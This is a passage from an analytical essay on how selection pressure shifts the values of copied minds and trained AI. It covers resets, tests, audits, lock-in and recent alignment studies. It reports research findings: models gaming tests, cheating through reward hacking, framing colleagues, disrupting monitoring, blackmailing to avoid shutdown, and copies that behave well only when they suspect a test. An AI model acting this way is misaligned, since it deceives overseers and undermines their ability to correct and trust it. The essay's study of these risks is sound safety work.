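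An impatient lineage would do much worse. If it spent 1% of its resources on hospitals each month and its rival spent nothing, then after 120 months it would be only 30% as large as the rival, because

$$0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$$

According to this argument, competition selects for patience but not for any particular final goal. This could be good, because people who care mainly about their own comfort over the next few years would lose influence to people who care about the distant future, many of whom might be altruists. However, patience would protect a tyrant's goals as well as an altruist's.

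The argument is strong for an ideal planner, but the engineer isn't one. She checks welds because skipping a check bothers her, not because she has calculated the effect on the world in a century. Most human values seem to be habits and feelings about things close at hand, and many can't be postponed. She wants to have dinner with her daughter tonight, and if she puts it off for ten years, the girl will have grown up. A copy that spends those years working loses most of its chances to act on that value rather than saving them for later.

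In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that even patient goals would eventually be replaced. Evolution has left humans with "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". Hanson expects that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know plainly that they value having more descendants, because such a simple aim works better in changing environments. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own lineage may help civilisation today, but fewer people in later generations will be inclined to build bridges.

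A perfect planner could avoid that mistake by putting off the bridge. Imperfect planners would sometimes build it too early or misjudge when the competition was over, an error that a lineage that directly wanted descendants could never make. A wide range of final goals could therefore survive if copies became patient and competent planners within a few rounds. If that took hundreds of rounds, selection would change many of their goals first.

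Waiting also doesn't help with values that forbid something. The engineer won't sign off on a doubtful weld, even for a good cause. A patient copy that wanted safe bridges in the long run might sign today to stay in business, but a copy that kept the engineer's rule would lose the sale. If refusals reduce growth by 1% each month, the rule carries the same penalty as the impatient hospitals. The argument from patience applies to goals about what the world should eventually be like, but the hopeful argument depends heavily on restraint in the present. Most people wouldn't want a copy in charge of hospital beds if it would break any rule now for the sake of a better future.

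Work can also change the copy. If a copy acts ruthlessly every day for ten years while privately planning to be kind, it may stop planning to be kind. Emulations would pass on any such changes. Further training of an imitation model adjusts the whole model, so it could also change a private aim. Bostrom notes that even survivors who kept their love of life might have to suppress it permanently to stay competitive. The company in the engineer's example ranks its copies again every month, so they never reach a point where they can safely stop competing.

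Selection does not preserve a goal that makes no difference to the score, so the goal can drift by chance, especially in a company that keeps few templates. Patient copies would have a strong reason to guard against this drift, but they would need the tools and their owner's permission.

### When editing a mind pays

Hanson's copies stay human largely because nobody can edit them, and he never expected that to last. In 1994 he already wrote that many of his predictions might fail once people could substantially modify brains or build human-level AI at a competitive price. He also expected somebody to try crude changes before then, using the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and to rerun the experiment from the same saved state. But he suspected that ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary.

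*Alexander on Age of Em* quotes Alexander's prediction that companies will remove sexual desire about ten minutes after the first emulations appear, then add stimulants until workers never want to think about anything except their task. He writes that such a worker "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay". Hanson replies that minds are full of parts that helped our ancestors compete, so a company would do better to repair and reuse those parts than to remove them.

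Both could be right at different times. Early editors would understand very little, and most of their changes would do harm, but they would need only one success. A reader of Hanson's reply imagined an emulation that does the same work with 10% less computing power. Its copies could take over an entire industry, and the researchers who made it might collect 5% of the copies' wages as a fee. With rewards like that, many people would look for the next improvement. If the successful edit also made the copies slightly callous, the callousness would spread with it, like the harmless mutation that hitchhiked in yeast.

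Shulman expects competition to force even dangerous changes on everyone. Suppose an alteration raises output by 20% but carries a 5% risk of insanity or changed values. A cautious company might refuse it, but if wages are at subsistence level, its copies can no longer afford their hardware. Groups that keep refusing such alterations disappear, and the population accumulates the effects of many risky changes.

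Some companies might use software that isn't copied from a person. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, warns that AIs with no duty to respect human life and property could outcompete those that want to protect humanity. He compares the AIs without that duty to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in a test tube because shorter strands copied faster. Another reader of Caplan's post thought that companies would want self-driving cars rather than emulations with a talent for driving, especially if people demanded a minimum wage for emulations.

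This is a serious problem for Hanson's forecast, which depends on emulations arriving before capable AI. In the talk, Hanson estimated that AI would take another two to four centuries to reach human level at its past rate of progress, which now looks far too long. If emulations arrive after capable AI, they will immediately face purpose-built competitors, and the period in which faithful copies of people do most of the world's work may never happen. Imitation models have never been black boxes in Hanson's sense, because anyone who has the file can edit the model from the start by training it further.

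A faithful copy of the engineer could still find work where clients specifically wanted a human judgement, or where the law required one. Work that existed only because of the law would end if the law were repealed.

### Accepting some change

More recently, Hanson has argued that selection among digital minds might do some good. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says modern cultures are drifting in their norms and status markers, which a group mostly has to share, rather than in their songs or technology. Compared with a few centuries ago, there are fewer distinct cultures, they change faster from within, and badly adapted ones rarely die out. Hanson thinks falling birth rates are one result, and that a shrinking population will halt innovation after a bit more than half a century's worth of further progress.

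Digital minds would solve the population problem, since people could make as many as they liked. They are less certain to stop the drift, because they would inherit our norms and our admiration for people who overturn norms. But they would face much stronger selection. With wages at subsistence level, a culture that managed itself badly could fall to poverty, disease or war, as cultures did in the past. If humans kept digital minds in something like slavery, the minds couldn't form their own cultures, and Hanson thinks the drift would continue until the minds revolted. He considers this a neglected downside of efforts to make AI safe.

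Hanson concludes that we should accept changes in the values of digital minds, as long as they are roughly similar in style and degree to the changes biological humans would have gone through without digital minds. He sees stopping evolution as the only alternative, and rejects it in *On Evolved Values* because it would take a strong government over all of civilisation and might leave civilisation slowly rotting.

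Hanson has a point that people don't normally treat every change in values as a loss. Few of us want to hold all of our great-grandparents' views, and the engineer will probably change her mind about many things by the time she is 70. But a culture can survive competition without being good for anyone. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call the result an improvement.

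Hanson's standard would also be very hard to apply, because nobody can know how human values would have changed without digital minds. He would accept the change even if it came much faster. At a thousand times human speed, the engineer's copies would live through 10,000 years in a decade. After that long, their values might seem natural to them, but the engineer's daughter would be only ten years older and would have to drive over the bridges they designed.

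## Ways to hold a copied mind's values fixed

A company that doesn't want its copies to change can keep the engineer's original scan unchanged and go back to it at any time, which bacteria can't do. It can also test a copy before making a thousand more of it, and change what the monthly ranking rewards.

One round of pruning changes average scruple by *i* × *r* × *H* × *s*, where *i* is the severity of the pruning, *r* is the correlation between scruple and heritable output, *H* reflects how much of output is heritable, and *s* is how widely the copies differ in the scruple they pass on. Resets would reduce *s*, and starting every round from the scan would reduce it to zero. Scoring copies on their conduct would offset a negative *r*. Testing templates would add a separate round of selection for scruple. The formula leaves out accidental changes in copying, which belong to the second term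 of the Price equation. Error-checked storage would prevent these.

### Going back to an earlier state

If the company starts every month's copies from the original scan, then no matter how harshly it ranks them, nothing they pick up during the month can pass to later copies. Shulman expects superorganisms to use such resets to keep their members' values the same.

A copy can still change during the month before a reset, and the reset undoes changes only in what it erases. If each copy leaves advice for its successors and the company passes on the advice of the ten best copies, a note that a certain client never reads the calculations will spread much as a careless habit would.

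A reset also erases what the copy has learned. Suppose a copy needs six months to learn a new building code, the design software and how a client works, and the company resets it to the scan after seven months. The company gets only one useful month out of seven, so each useful hour takes seven times as much computer time. Nobody could sell such work in a market where a 2% difference decides which copies can afford to run.

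The company could instead save the copy at the end of the sixth month and return it to that state after each month of work. It would pay for the training once and use the result for a thousand copies. But all of them would inherit any changes to the copy's values during training. The table uses the earlier rough estimate that a copy's values move by about 0.13 human standard deviations a month, in random steps.

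| Schedule | Running time spent on useful work | Typical change in a copy's values by the end, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the scan after seven months | 14% | 0.34 |
| Back to the six-month state after each month of work | Nearly 100% | 0.34, of which all copies share 0.32 |
| No reset for ten years | 95% | 1.4, if change keeps accumulating |

Resetting a copy to its six-month state every month suits jobs that take less than a month, such as checking a set of drawings. But a bridge takes years, and at each reset the copy would forget the last site visit and the reason for moving a pier. A copy that worked on the bridge for three years without resets would remember all this, but its values would typically have moved by about 0.8 standard deviations.

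*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers the same problem on a much larger scale, asking whether an institution run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It concludes that the institution couldn't act competently if it constantly reset every mind. Instead, it suggests letting experienced minds do the work and having fresher ones check it. In engineering, for example, copies that had spent much less time on a project would have to approve each new design. Before an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed.

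Suppose the copy that has spent three years working on the bridge wants to skip a load test, and ten fresh copies of the engineer object. The old copy may have grown careless, or it may know something the file leaves out. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. The old copy could also write one that makes a bad decision sound sensible. The fresh copies could study the project for longer, but after six months they would no longer be fresh. This kind of supervision is therefore better at preventing disasters than at judging everyday decisions.

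### Testing a copy before multiplying it

A company can test a digital mind far more thoroughly than an employer can test a person. Finnveden and colleagues describe starting thousands of conversations from the same saved state, each with a different partner. Testers could make some of them stressful, simulate the effects of drugs in others, and let a few run for years. Software could monitor the simulated brain for signs of lying during the tests.

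Even a mediocre test could outweigh the selection against scruple in the earlier example. Suppose the company still wants a hundred templates from a thousand copies. It takes the best 200 on output, tests them for scruple, and keeps the better half. Pruning on output is now milder, with *i* at 1.40, so it lowers average scruple by 0.10*s*. Keeping the better half on a test has an intensity of 0.80. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with lasting scruple, the test raises average scruple by

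$$0.80 \times 0.5 \times s = 0.40\,s$$

Scruple now rises by about 0.30*s* per round instead of falling by 0.12*s*. A test with a correlation of only 0.12 would hold it steady. The company has to pay for the tests, and output improves a little over a fifth more slowly.

But a copy can also score well because it recognises tests and behaves well during them. If that ability correlates with the test score as strongly as scruple does, and varies as much between copies, it will rise just as fast. With *s* at a fifth of a human standard deviation, it would rise by 1.6 human standard deviations in 20 rounds. By then, most copies might behave perfectly whenever they suspected a test, so the scores would be a very poor measure of scruple. Selection on output would start to lower scruple again, even though test scores were higher than ever.

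The company could reserve some tests for auditing and never use them to choose templates, so that selection wouldn't favour copies that pass them. This takes discipline, because a manager who responds to a bad audit by choosing different templates has started to select on the audit too.

Finnveden and colleagues think testers could hide most signs of a test, because testers as capable as the copy would notice the same giveaways. But some situations are hard to fake and easy to recognise. For example, a copy could decide to misbehave only after seeing the factors of a particular number too large for the testers to factor. It would be nearly as hard to stage ten years of work with real clients, or real control of a city's hospital beds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a mind whenever it meets something that nobody could have tested. Resetting copies often would also help, since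 a copy that runs for only a month can get into fewer situations that the testers missed.

### Paying for good conduct

The company could also put conduct into the monthly score. An auditor would recheck a random sample of each copy's welds and award points for proper checks. In the earlier example, output scores had a correlation of −0.07 with scruple. If the audit results correlate at 0.5 with lasting scruple, the company can cancel this by giving conduct a seventh of the weight it gives output, with both in standard deviations:

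$$-0.07 + \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.5 \approx 0$$

If the ranking gave any more weight to conduct, it would favour scrupulous copies. Audits of real work are harder to cheat than staged tests, because a copy would have to guess which welds the auditor will check. But audits take time that the auditors could have spent designing bridges, and they reward only the kinds of conduct that the auditors examine.

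### Damaged files and shared mistakes

A saved state can eventually change without anybody touching it, because disks fail and stray errors flip single bits. Suppose the engineer's state takes up a thousand trillion bits, and each has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. A single file would pick up a billion errors a year. If the company keeps three files, compares them every year and takes the majority value for each bit, about 3,000 errors a year get through. With five files, it can expect one error in a century.

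Finnveden and colleagues explain that the same method works for calculation. Several machines perform each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. The extra hardware per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even long calculations need little of it. Storing the files in different cities also protects them against fires and earthquakes. But these safeguards don't prevent values from drifting, because a copy can learn to skip checks even when its hardware makes no errors.

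Voting can also remove some of the random drift in values. Suppose nine copies vote on whether to skip a load test, and each has an independent 10% chance of having become careless enough to agree. A majority will vote to skip it less than 0.1% of the time. But if the same demanding client has worn all nine down, or if the engineer they were copied from never understood load tests, they will all make the same mistake.

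A single trusted template makes this problem much worse. If a thousand engineers each have a 1% chance of misunderstanding how salt weakens a certain steel, about ten of them will get it wrong, and the others may notice. If the thousand are copies of one engineer, there is a 1% chance that they all get it wrong, in which case every bridge has the flaw and no colleague can spot it. The company could use templates from several people, but it would have to vet and keep testing each one.

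### Stolen copies and careless operators

All these measures depend on the people who run the computers. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, who points out that anybody with access to the system can erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without its knowledge. A thief who stole the engineer's scan could skip the tests and delete any copies that disobeyed. If a copy refused to help with something dangerous, the thief could restart her repeatedly, with a different story each time, and she would not remember the earlier attempts.

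Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation should be comparatively safe if owners can stop others from stealing their processing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing research methods and software, which they think would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but possibly more dangerous otherwise.

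A company can undo the restraint of others without stealing anything. Suppose 99 of 100 equally large companies use resets, tests and audits, and the last one grows 5% faster each month because it uses none of them. In about eight years, it will be as large as all the others together. Half of all copied workers could then come from unrestrained selection, even if the 99 kept their copies exactly as the engineer was. To prevent that, somebody would have to inspect every company, including those in countries that don't trust one another.

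### Inspectors from rival groups

Shulman proposes a way for two such countries to enforce a treaty, for instance one restricting dangerous technology. Each country chooses copies from a lineage it trusts and sends them to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects its members from tampering. All the inspectors can check the same camera feeds, and each has a separate way to alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide a coded report about the other country's missiles. The program also regularly resets the team to a saved state, so the inspectors forget any secrets they saw.

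The idea is clever because the reset keeps the inspectors both loyal and discreet. But it also makes them forget any tricks they have uncovered. A company hiding unregulated copies could learn from every inspection, while the inspectors would arrive as inexperienced as before unless both countries agreed on a new template. The program would also have to be secure against governments with strong reasons to break into it.

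Shulman warns that a government could use the same methods on its own people. It could copy one loyal official's saved state billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy watching each resident. Dictators have always had to worry that soldiers would refuse an order or join a coup, but these soldiers would be replaced by fresh copies before they drifted far enough to do either. Salamon jokes that "Big Brother" could restart people from disk to preserve their goals, but suggests that moral objections might prevent such a system.

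Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of society is locked in when it becomes extremely hard to change. They argue that a dominant institution staffed by loyal AI could last for at least millions of years. They don't predict that anyone will build one, and they note that some stability might be necessary to preserve liberal democracy.

Even a well-meaning institution could do harm by preventing people from changing their minds for good reasons. If a court had saved copies of its judges' minds in 1800 and restarted them for every case since, the judges would be as honest as before, but most would still think that women shouldn't vote. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could prevent changes that come from reflection as well as harmful drift. If a mind learns something and then disagrees with its earlier self, the institution has to decide which version to trust. A very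 cautious institution could avoid that decision by keeping its minds away from unsettling arguments, but it could then preserve even values that made no sense.

Fixing a few prohibitions and letting everything else change would be less risky. A ban on certain weapons, for instance, would work without perfect agreement about borderline cases. The engineer's copies could be free to change their politics as long as they never approved a doubtful weld.

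Chomanski would protect emulations through competing institutions. If many independent companies offered computers for emulations to run on, a copy mistreated by one company might be able to move to another. This would make tyranny harder, but it would also give careless operators more places to work. A world government could stop those operators, but nobody could escape that government if it were bad.

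### What the engineer would be agreeing to

If copies of the engineer are persons, many of these measures could wrong them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company makes Emma believe she has escaped, to see what she will do. It stages betrayals and bereavements to find out whether they change her goals. After each bad choice, it erases her memory, alters her mind and tests her again, deleting many copies in the process.

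Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this could wrong Emma, including destruction, deception, surveillance and brainwashing. Several are hard to separate from the safeguards. A test works best if the copy doesn't know about it, so testing may involve deceiving it, and a reset destroys whoever the copy has become. Monthly resets would destroy all thousand of the engineer's copies every month, including those that pruning would have kept.

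How bad this is depends partly on what a reset does to a person. If it is like forgetting a month, the company might make up for it with a pleasant month. If it is death, the company would cause 120,000 deaths in ten years. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that emulations have moral interests like ours would make such treatment hard to justify. At 1%, the expected number of deaths would still be 1,200.

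The company could store old copies without deleting them, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this solves the problem, since somebody has to decide when to save a copy and make sure nobody destroys the file. Keeping every copy running would be far more expensive. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, worries that if we are not allowed to switch off a person, we are not allowed to switch off that person's emulation either, and could end up caring for many damaged emulations with no hope of a cure.

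Copies might also object to being ended. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson doesn't expect them to resist. The reviewer thinks ending copies could cause a great deal of conflict, but adds that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a revolt.

Consent is a particular problem for Emma because the process she would be agreeing to also shapes what she agrees to. It is less of a problem for the engineer, because the company can ask her before the scan. She could even agree to tests that she won't recognise, as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are getting the drug. But her copies would be subject to that decision, and one of them might change its mind. The company could then restore that copy to an earlier state in which it still agreed.

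A conscientious engineer might let a company reset and test her copies because she knows that people get careless, and would want somebody to stop her before a bridge fell down. She might also refuse, because she would be agreeing on behalf of thousands of copies who would all remember her daughter and would lose whatever they had become when they were reset. If the company insisted on frequent resets and staged bereavements, it would lose some of the people whose values it most wanted to copy, and more of the remaining volunteers would care little about what happened to their copies. She would be more likely to accept audits of her work, tests that didn't cause great distress, and a promise to store her copies when their work ended. Those terms would give the company less control over drift, but the company could offer them honestly to someone it had reason to trust.

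## How trained AI compares

Language models, the networks behind current AI assistants, also begin by imitating people. Developers first train a network to predict human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An imitation model of the engineer would go through the same two stages if her company retrained it to increase its output. It would have imitated one person instead of millions, and it would probably get less reinforcement learning.

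Human-derived minds and trained AI differ only in degree. Researchers can already use language models to study what happens to roughly human starting values when somebody selects for results.

### A character learned from everybody

To predict how a story continues, a network has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network trained this way learns to simulate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

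Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When somebody asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began a reply for Claude with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model named paperclips as the goal, which is the standard goal of runaway AI in stories and thought experiments. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have ever rewarded an interest in paperclips.

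Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. Certain patterns of activity appear when a network reads about a secretive or sycophantic person, and artificially strengthening such a pattern makes the Assistant secretive or sycophantic as well.

A trained assistant therefore starts with something like human values, but not those of any particular person. The engineer's company could ask her colleagues what she was like, whereas an assistant's character is drawn from many characters, including swindlers and killer robots. Developers can, however, aim for a better character than any real volunteer's. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after ideal reflection. Hubinger finds it a close call and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about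 future models. This is one Anthropic employee's opinion of an Anthropic model. If it is roughly right, a human origin gives a copy little advantage unless the company chooses the person carefully.

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a network's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might have its own aims and only play the Assistant, as Yudkowsky's alien actress might play the engineer.

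### Rewarding replies instead of choosing copies

The company chooses among whole minds when it prunes its engineers, whereas reinforcement learning works on single pieces of behaviour. In one simple version, called rejection fine-tuning, the network generates several replies to the same request, a judge picks the best, and developers train the network on only that reply. The training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each adjustable number in the network would make the chosen reply more probable, then changes all the numbers accordingly.

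The Price equation describes this as well as it describes pruning, with replies in place of copies. Suppose an imitation model of the engineer skips an optional check in 10% of its replies. It writes two replies to every request, and if only one of them skips the check, the judge prefers that one 60% of the time because it gets to the point faster. If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, the new share of replies that skip the check is

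$$0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.118$$

The first part covers requests where both replies skip the check, and the second covers those where only one does. The share passes 50% after 12 rounds and reaches 85% after 20.

This example doesn't require lasting differences between copies, because reinforcement learning can use chance variation that pruning mostly loses. If an emulated engineer skipped one check on a whim and became a template that month, her successors would probably inherit little of the whim. When a network skips a check by chance and is rewarded, training makes it more likely to skip the check again.

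Training also combines lessons more easily than selection among copies does. Thousands of winning replies all change the same network, so it can gain a useful checklist from one and a neat calculation from another. If two lineages of copies had each learned one of these, they would have to compete, as the bacteria did. The network also has no private month of experience in which a grudge against a junior colleague could form.

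The parameters that produce one of a model's replies also help produce all the others, so rewarding a habit in one kind of task can change behaviour in tasks that nobody scored. Breeders call a similar effect a correlated response. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens and whether the side effects are bad.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote two versions. Another language model used short biographies to simulate twenty people choosing between them.

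In one method, El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used another language model to look for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
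|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material. A post about a bombing gave 80 deaths, where the article had said at least 78. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in the posts. They did all this despite instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

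El and Zou conclude that competition consistently erodes alignment, which somewhat overstates their results. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better, so the extra falsehoods can't have helped sales much. The abstract also combines figures from different training runs. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

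Still, false content rose in five of the six cases after very mild selection. Keeping the better of two replies has a selection intensity of about 0.56 if scores follow a bell curve, compared with 2.67 for keeping the best ten of a thousand copies. El and Zou also went through the training data only once, whereas the engineer's company prunes its copies 120 times.

### Models that learn to cheat

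A sales pitch with a false claim is the kind of thing that the training rewarded, but bad behavior can also appear in tasks unrelated to the training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that some of its models had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, a form of reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the work). The same models then behaved badly in tests that had nothing to do with programming.

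Nobody outside Anthropic could check this directly, because the company keeps its models and much of its training method private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. They gave the models programming problems with three loopholes that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

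Training can only reward a model for using a loophole if the model tries it, so the researchers made sure the models knew about the loopholes. In one version of the experiment, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. In the other version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the loopholes. Only the two Olmo models then learned to use the loopholes.

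The next table shows how the Olmo models from the second version behaved afterwards. In one test, they could frame a colleague, and in another, they could disrupt a system that monitored them. The two runs of each model differed only in their random numbers.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average over all the tests of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
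| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Learning to cheat didn't cause all of this. The smaller Olmo also got slightly worse when the researchers trained it on the same problems without loopholes, so the extra effect of cheating is less certain for that model than for the larger one. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but behaved better than before in the other tests. The risk is real, but Golechha and colleagues describe the spread to other kinds of bad behaviour as inconsistent.

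Marks and colleagues offer an explanation for why training a model on one kind of bad behavior can lead to others. In the text the network learned from, people who cheat in one way are more likely to be dishonest in other ways, so rewarding a cheating reply strengthens the kinds of character who would give it. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would also write it if asked.

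Copied engineers might change in a similar way, though by a different mechanism. An engineer who fakes load tests every day may come to think of herself as a person who fakes things. If so, a manager who told the copies that a check was optional would do less damage than one who said it was required and then promoted the copies that skipped it.

Golechha and colleagues also found that, with a high penalty for straying from its original predictions, the larger Olmo more often worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway. They aren't sure why, but an inspector who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the cheating.

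### Alignment training that carries over

Developers can also train for good conduct directly. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for instance to stop an engineer from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this in new situations as well as familiar ones. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in staged dilemmas that offered it a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

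| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

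The second row is disappointing, since the model had seen about ten thousand examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test. Adding good reasons to the examples worked far better. The last row is the most encouraging, because in that training the model only advised people facing dilemmas and never faced one itself. It also trained on far less text, and did better in a broader audit than models trained on imitations of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step where Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

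In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about those values and on stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They then found that this kind of improvement survived reinforcement learning.

This result may not apply to the engineer, because the reinforcement learning in this check rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier training. The company in the example rewards output, which may push the other way. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training encourages cheating.

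Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt also generalised poorly, and they picked their best methods from many that they tried.

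New problems also keep turning up. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic explored other simulated jobs and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human go-between. A company that trained the dishonesty out of one kind of engineering report would likewise have to check the site diaries, the invoices and other records it hadn't considered.

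### Generations of models and imperfect tests

These experiments follow a model through one course of training. But developers build new models partly from old ones, reusing their data, designs and sometimes the networks themselves, and they choose which models to keep partly by test scores. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated the possible effects of this reuse and selection over many generations.

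Each model in the simulation is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has two scores. One is how good the belief looks on an alignment test, and the other is how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good and does harm. If the two scores follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

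This gives 25% when the test is useless and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. Models that score well on the test are then more likely to leave descendants.

By the end, about 35% of beliefs were deceptive with a useless test and none were with a perfect one. If descendants were exact copies, stricter selection mostly made the population settle sooner and barely changed where it settled. Eicher then let descendants swap some of their beliefs for new ones. Under strict selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did slightly less good than under mild selection.

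One attempted fix was to keep rewriting the test questions to catch common deceptive beliefs, but this lowered the models' real value. Another was to have the testers gradually get better at telling good beliefs from bad ones. This cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' scores, which would make it unpopular with companies. Combining both fixes in a population that could also acquire new beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the three changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

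In this simulation, beliefs act independently, their real value mostly stays fixed, and no model infers what the testers want. Its percentages therefore can't predict anything about actual AI, but the mechanism applies equally to a company that chooses its templates with a conduct test. The copies would have the advantage of all starting with the engineer's beliefs. Until a month of experience had made them different, a bad test could select no deceptive habits except any she already had.

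### The two kinds of mind side by side

An imitation model falls between an emulation and a trained AI, so it has its own column here.

| | Emulation | Imitation model | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Those of one known person, if the copy is accurate | A guess at one person's values from records | A character from many people's writing, which developers then refine |
| Source of variation | Lasting effects of each copy's experience | Chance differences between replies, and retraining on each copy's work | Chance differences between replies, and the developers' choice of data and tasks |
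| Strength of selection | As strong as the pruning, but high running costs limit it | Strong if the company retrains it for output | Strong, because reward can act on every reply |
| Ease of inspection | Every simulated cell is visible, but nobody has practice at reading them | The same tools as for trained AI, plus comparison with the person | The best tools so far, though still unreliable |
| Ease of reset | Technically easy, but may destroy a person | Easy | Easy, and developers can retrain it differently |
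| Cost of running | Very high | Low | Low |

The cost of running an emulation affects how much selection there would be. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If an emulation needs 20 bytes to record the current state of each one, it needs 3.4 million gigabytes of fast memory, which would fill 42,500 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, one copy of the engineer would cost $85,000 an hour, and a thousand copies running nonstop for a month would cost about $61 billion.

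Nobody would cull thousands of emulations at that price. Removing the weakest 90% of the synapses might make them ten times cheaper, if the copies still behaved like the engineer, but $8,500 an hour is still far more than her salary. The first emulations would therefore face much less selection of this kind than a cheap imitation model or an ordinary AI assistant. They could be safer because hardly anyone could afford to run enough of them, but that protection would weaken as computing got cheaper.

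### Known characters and testable ones

Suppose a city must choose between an emulation of an engineer and a trained AI to manage its hospital beds. The engineer has the better track record, but built it without ever holding that kind of power.

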